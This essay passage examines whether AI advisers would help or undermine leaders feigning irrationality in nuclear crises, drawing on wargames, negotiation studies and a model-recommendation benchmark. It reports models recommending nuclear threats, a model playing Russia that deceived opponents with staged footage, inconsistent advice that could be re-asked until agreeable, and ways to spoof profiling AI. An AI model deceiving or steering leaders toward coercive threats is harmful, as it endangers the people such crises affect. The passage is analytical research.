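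Hearing about the AI had no overall effect on the results. Women averaged 84 points out of a possible 160 if they heard about it and 91 if they didn't, while men averaged 93 and 87, respectively. The difference in effect between women and men was statistically significant, but the effect wasn't significant for either group alone. Participants' planned opening offers didn't clearly change either.

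Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, found a larger effect when people thought a machine was doing the bargaining. Groups of three divided 12 points, and any two players could make a deal without the third. The screen labelled some players as AI, although all 2,234 participants were human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18 percent less per round. The penalty was almost the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person.

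People may react more strongly to an AI that makes decisions than to one that helps a human make them, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this. A leader with an AI adviser is more like Bahmani's coached negotiator than like an AI delegate.

Researchers could easily test this directly by extending Schwartz and Horowitz's survey about an invasion of Estonia, which already compares a nuclear threat under human control with an automated one. They could add a version in which Putin makes the same threat after consulting an AI, and another in which he makes it against the AI's advice. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) has imagined a similar situation, in which the United States has an AI adviser while China blockades Taiwan, and suggested that the effects might be greater if the United States knew its adversaries had one too.

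### Advice to make a threat

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with experts in a wargame about the Taiwan Strait. The 214 experts formed 48 teams advising the US president. They first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after it misfired and killed members of a Chinese militia. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating whole teams and their discussions.

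GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. Where the models differed from the experts, they were not always more violent. For example, the simulated teams were more likely to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon. But when the researchers added the president's priorities to the instructions, the last of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels.

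These models are long out of date, and the study recorded what teams would do, not whether they would make a threat they didn't mean. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) separates making a threat from carrying it out. It gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and asked what a nuclear-armed state should do. The options were no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The models recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent of their answers, depending on the model, and nuclear use in less than 2 percent.

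A government can sincerely threaten something it hopes never to do, so an adviser that often recommends nuclear threats and almost never recommends nuclear use may or may not be advising a bluff. The benchmark ended after one answer, but researchers could investigate further by telling the models that the target had refused and asking what to do next. If a model usually recommended backing down, its original advice would amount to a bluff. The model would be advising the leader to feign irrationality only if it also suggested making the leader look willing to do something no sane leader would do.

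In otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when the leader's country was North Korea and 10 percent of the time when it was the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that the difference might reflect real differences in strategy, since some weaker states rely on the threat of early nuclear use. Some answers cited a country's stated policy, such as China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

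The same adviser could also give different advice if the leader asked again. Each model answered every prompt five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who wanted support for a reckless threat could keep asking until the model gave it.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reports that users could also substantially influence how escalatory a model's recommendations were by changing the prompt or the setting that controls how random its output is. The advice a leader receives may therefore depend as much on the staff who configured the system as on the model.

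### Coaching the performance

By default, a language model may be bad at coaching a leader to feign irrationality. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia in a game against 15 defence attachés and military representatives from 12 NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the game's crisis, which began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The AI was the adversary rather than an adviser, but its choices show what sort of coercion it devised when acting as a state known for nuclear threats.

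The AI playing Russia preferred pressure it could deny or justify. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage and ordered covert undersea operations. It never made nuclear threats or appeared emotional. Experts on Russia found it more measured than the Kremlin. One said that Russia often treats escalation as a repeated game of chicken, an approach largely missing from the AI's play.

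The AI did deceive its opponents. It also declared a safety zone around the platform under a maritime convention that doesn't provide for such zones, as the Latvian attaché noticed. This could have been a legal bluff, but Wolfe treats it as a factual error, like the AI's offer of better terms on nonexistent gas exports to Poland. In both cases, the AI did not try to seem less rational than it was.

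The instructions discouraged a madman strategy, so the model's calm doesn't show that it was incapable of one. They penalized escalation and gave weights to Russian institutions but none to anger or brinkmanship. Wolfe also suspects that training on a lot of written theory makes models default to reasoned, consensus-like answers. Gemini's more erratic play in Payne's simulated nuclear crisis came after it had read a profile of an unpredictable premier. So someone who wants coaching in how to seem mad can probably get it by asking, though nobody has tested how convincing the result would be.

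If a leader asks an AI adviser for help with looking unhinged, the leader has chosen the tactic. But if the leader asks only how to win and the adviser proposes a public display of rage, the tactic comes from the AI, although a human does the acting. This would meet the origin condition for feigning. Researchers could look for it by giving current models a losing position and reading the plans they propose.

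Existing coaching tools mostly teach the opposite skill. Harvard's Program on Negotiation describes ACE, an AI coach that detects users' negotiating mistakes and gives them feedback. Its developers studied transcripts of negotiations between business students to work out how to detect mistakes. Such a coach would presumably count an outburst as a mistake unless told it was deliberate.

AI support can make people better bargainers, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The podcast episode *The Future of Negotiation*, from AI meets Negotiation Expertise, summarises an experiment with 120 experienced negotiators. When only one side used a language model, assisted buyers gained 48 percent more value than their counterparts and assisted sellers 41 percent more. These figures come from a summary by people who promote such tools, and they don't show whether the assisted negotiators became tougher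 or just better prepared.

### Do people follow the advice?

A madman strategy would need the leader to follow an adviser's script closely, and people often don't. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. In one game they could ask an AI adviser for a proposal, in another an AI coach commented on their proposals, and in a third they could let the AI act for them. The adviser, coach and delegate all used the same model, which traded better than people did.

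Participants liked the adviser best, with 44 percent preferring it and 19 percent preferring to delegate. But the groups' combined gains rose significantly only when participants could delegate. With the adviser or coach, people changed or ignored the AI's proposals and moved back toward the trades they would have made alone. A leader given a script for a public rage might likewise cut the parts that felt embarrassing or dangerous.

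Officials may behave differently from people trading chips. Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University recruited almost 700 emergency-management and homeland-security professionals from the United States, Germany and elsewhere for an experiment on how AI affects their decisions. According to Labroots (2025), the experiment involved simulated AI threats, and Whyte published it in the *Journal of Homeland Security and Emergency Management*. In an account from the VCU Wilder School, he describes "replacement mentalities", in which professionals come to believe that AI will change everything and leave no place for them. He warns that the usual methods of combating bias and uncertainty may then stop working.

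Whyte's experiment bears on advisers only indirectly, because his participants were facing threats, not deciding whether to accept a machine's recommendation. Officials who think AI has made their judgement obsolete might defer to it too readily, or they might distrust it and hesitate. Samotin calls these dangers automation bias and algorithm aversion. If an AI adviser recommended a reckless threat, the first would make officials more likely to accept the recommendation and the second would make them less likely to.

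### Consulting a machine while acting mad

Kissinger weakened Nixon's madman act by telling the Soviet ambassador privately how flexible Nixon could be. An AI adviser might do similar damage if others simply know that the leader has one. A leader who seems too enraged to compare the costs of war and peace is less convincing if everyone knows that his staff have just given him a table of those costs. A leader whose AI summarises every warning would also lose Mossadegh's advantage of seeming not to understand threats.

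How much an AI adviser damages the credibility of a leader's threats should depend on the kind of madness the leader is feigning. A leader who wants to seem unpredictable has to look unable or unwilling to calculate, but a fanatic with Ellsberg's abnormal payoffs could consult an AI regularly without seeming any less fanatical. McManus thinks fanaticism is also the kind of madness that helps leaders most, as long as it concerns a single issue.

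An AI adviser might make some threats more credible. Ollerenshaw and Lee (2023) argue that a target judges a public threat partly by the ability of the leader who makes it, since leaders have to make decisions under difficult conditions with limited mental capacity. If an AI makes a leader seem more capable, the target may see the threat as a considered decision rather than a mistake. That would strengthen a threat that a sane leader might plausibly carry out, but would do little for one that makes sense only if the leader is mad.

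Evidence from other settings suggests that visible AI involvement can make a message less convincing. PsyPost describes a study in which people found companies' crisis messages more credible when a human had written them than when an AI had. This finding may not apply to leaders' threats, because a company in a crisis usually wants to seem sincere and competent, while a leader making a threat may want to seem dangerous.

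A leader could also use the adviser to seem harder to control, by letting the target learn that the AI had recommended compromise and that he had thrown the report away. But a sane leader could stage this by leaking a recommendation he had never meant to follow, and targets who knew that would discount the leak.

If the leader used a commercial model, the target could ask it the same question. This resembles reading another agent's code but would reveal much less, because the target wouldn't know the leader's exact prompt or the secret documents that came with it. Even with an identical prompt, the answer might differ, since the models in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark often gave inconsistent answers.

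### When the target profiles the leader

At least one government already uses AI to imitate foreign leaders. According to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, the CIA spent two years developing a tool that lets its analysts talk to virtual presidents and prime ministers. Analysts have long written profiles of leaders to predict their behaviour, and the chatbot helps with that work. Nover writes in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that the agency wants the public to know about the tool. A leader planning a madman act against the United States therefore has reason to expect that analysts will use AI to help interpret it.

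The political scientist Andrew Latham argues in Fortune that today's flow of information already makes it harder for a leader to feign irrationality. In Nixon's day, he writes, messages travelled slowly through a small number of diplomats and analysts, so a leader could appear unhinged without being "instantly decoded". An AI that compares each outburst with everything the leader has said before would presumably expose the act even faster. Consistency matters because, as Seitz and Talmadge point out in Lawfare, reputations form early and observers rarely believe in a madman who doesn't act like one throughout.

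An opinion article in Asia Times draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that leaders who change positions and contradict themselves are harder for AI to model, so erratic behaviour becomes more useful as governments come to rely on prediction. It is plausible that such leaders are harder to model, and Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, also expects limited data and the nature of AI reasoning to leave governments open to surprise. But a target that can't predict a leader may prepare for the worst, as the United States came to do with Qaddafi, rather than conclude that he is mad or that giving in would satisfy him.

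Language models may also be unable to tell real madness from an act. When Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist, and then as an aggressive sociopath, none of the three models changed its choices significantly. The simulated players also hardly ever disagreed with one another, which the researchers call a "farcical harmony". A model with those faults would simulate a mad leader and a sane one in much the same way. Newer models respond more readily to character descriptions, but if analysts tell one that a leader is erratic, it may play him that way and seem to confirm their assumption.

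An accurate profile of a leader is of limited use unless it is used well. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) examined negotiating agents that received a ranked list of the other side's preferences, and found a gap between representing that information and using it strategically over several turns. A government's AI could likewise describe a foreign leader well and still recommend a poor response.

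Leaders may also learn to tailor their behavior to influence an adversary's AI. In the CSIS game, players who knew about Purple's AI discussed sending signals to its algorithms as well as its leaders, and ways to spoof the systems that helped those leaders understand the crisis. A sane leader who wanted to seem mad could study what a profiling system treats as evidence of madness and behave accordingly.

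### What a public profiling test would do

Acharya and Grillo's crisis game can show how much a profile might change the risk of war. The calculation here extends their model by adding the profile as a test, with error rates invented for illustration.

In the example with a weak target, 10 of 1,000 leaders are mad, and 100 wars result. The target would surrender every time only if, before any attack, it put the chance that a leader is mad above 9.1 percent.

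Now suppose an AI examines each leader before the crisis and publishes its verdict. It flags 90 percent of mad leaders and 20 percent of sane ones. The flagged group then contains 9 mad leaders and 198 sane ones, so the chance that a flagged leader is mad is

9 / (9 + 198) = 4.3%.

This is more than four times the original prior but still below 9.1 percent, so the target still retaliates against ten of every eleven attackers, and sane leaders still pretend to be mad until there are ten pretenders for every mad leader. Among flagged leaders, 9 mad and 90 sane ones attack, causing 90 wars. Among the others, 1 mad leader and 10 sane ones attack, causing 10 wars.

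| Test and result | Mad leaders | Sane leaders | Chance the leader is mad | Attacks | Wars | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 20% of sane leaders: flagged | 9 | 198 | 4.3% | 99 | 90 | 43% |
| Flags 20% of sane leaders: not flagged | 1 | 792 | 0.1% | 11 | 10 | 1% |
| Flags 5% of sane leaders: flagged | 9 | About 50 | 15% | About 59 | 0 | 0% |
| Flags 5% of sane leaders: not flagged | 1 | About 940 | 0.1% | 11 | 10 | 1% |

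The first test sorts leaders into a dangerous group and a safe one, but there are still 100 wars in 1,000 crises. The test only changes which sane leaders pretend to be irrational. Being flagged as dangerous makes a sane leader's pretense more believable, so flagged leaders attack more often and the rest attack less often.

If a more accurate test flags only 5 percent of sane leaders, a flagged leader has a 15 percent chance of being mad. That is above the threshold, so the target surrenders at once to any flagged leader who attacks. Knowing this, every flagged leader attacks, sane or mad, and none of these attacks leads to war. Only unflagged leaders cause wars, and the overall risk of war falls to about 1 percent.

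The target gets this peace by surrendering about 60 times in 1,000 crises instead of 10. Its average payoff still rises slightly, from 2.78 to 2.86, because there are fewer attacks. The sane leaders whom the test wrongly flags gain more, since each gets 3 instead of the 2 that peace would bring.

That gain gives other sane leaders a reason to fool the test, but the peace would end if too many succeeded. The target surrenders automatically only while there are fewer than ten flagged sane leaders for each flagged mad one, or fewer than 90 in total. The test already flags about 50 sane leaders by mistake. If just over 40 more learned to trigger it, the chance that a flagged leader is mad would fall below 9.1 percent. The target would then start retaliating again, and the risk of war would rise back to 10 percent.

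These results also depend on the leader knowing the verdict. Suppose the target uses the less accurate test but keeps each result secret. A sane leader then knows only that he has a one in five chance of having been flagged, in which case the target may surrender. Over 1,000 crises, the target fights every unflagged attacker, and it would surrender to every flagged attacker unless at least 90 of them were sane. Since leaders can't tell whether they have been flagged, about 45 percent of all sane leaders must attack to reach that number. The result is roughly 415 wars, about four times as many as with no test. The CIA is closer to this case than to the public test, because it wants the public to know that it has a chatbot but doesn't publish the chatbot's answers.

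Real governments don't know a test's error rates so precisely, and they would have trouble measuring them because they have few confirmed cases of mad leaders to check the results against. A profile could therefore look reliable when it wasn't.

### Whether advisers calm a crisis

Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias, who wrote up the CSIS games, argue that AI can help keep the peace. Rivals often fight because they misjudge each other's strength and resolve, so algorithms that reduce uncertainty should support deterrence. They also expect a system trained on past data to treat war as unlikely, because most recorded intelligence flights and troop movements did not lead to war. In the games, players looked for diplomatic ways out and treated AI as a source of information. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* gives another reason for optimism, which is that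 users can adjust how aggressive the advice is.

Lamparth and colleagues advise caution because models differ from experts and from each other in ways that are hard to foresee. They also recall that when the US military tried replacing human wargamers with computer models decades ago, play became more "rational" and nuclear use more frequent. Jensen has since become more worried that advisers so ready to suggest nuclear threats could help make such threats seem normal, a danger that he, Atalan and other researchers warn about in their nuclear benchmark.

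CSIS's argument is strongest for wars that begin by mistake. An adviser that helps a leader see that a rival's bombers are only on an exercise removes a reason to fight. But sane leaders in Acharya and Grillo's game go to war without making any mistake of this kind, so giving both of them a perfect adviser would not change the risk of war.
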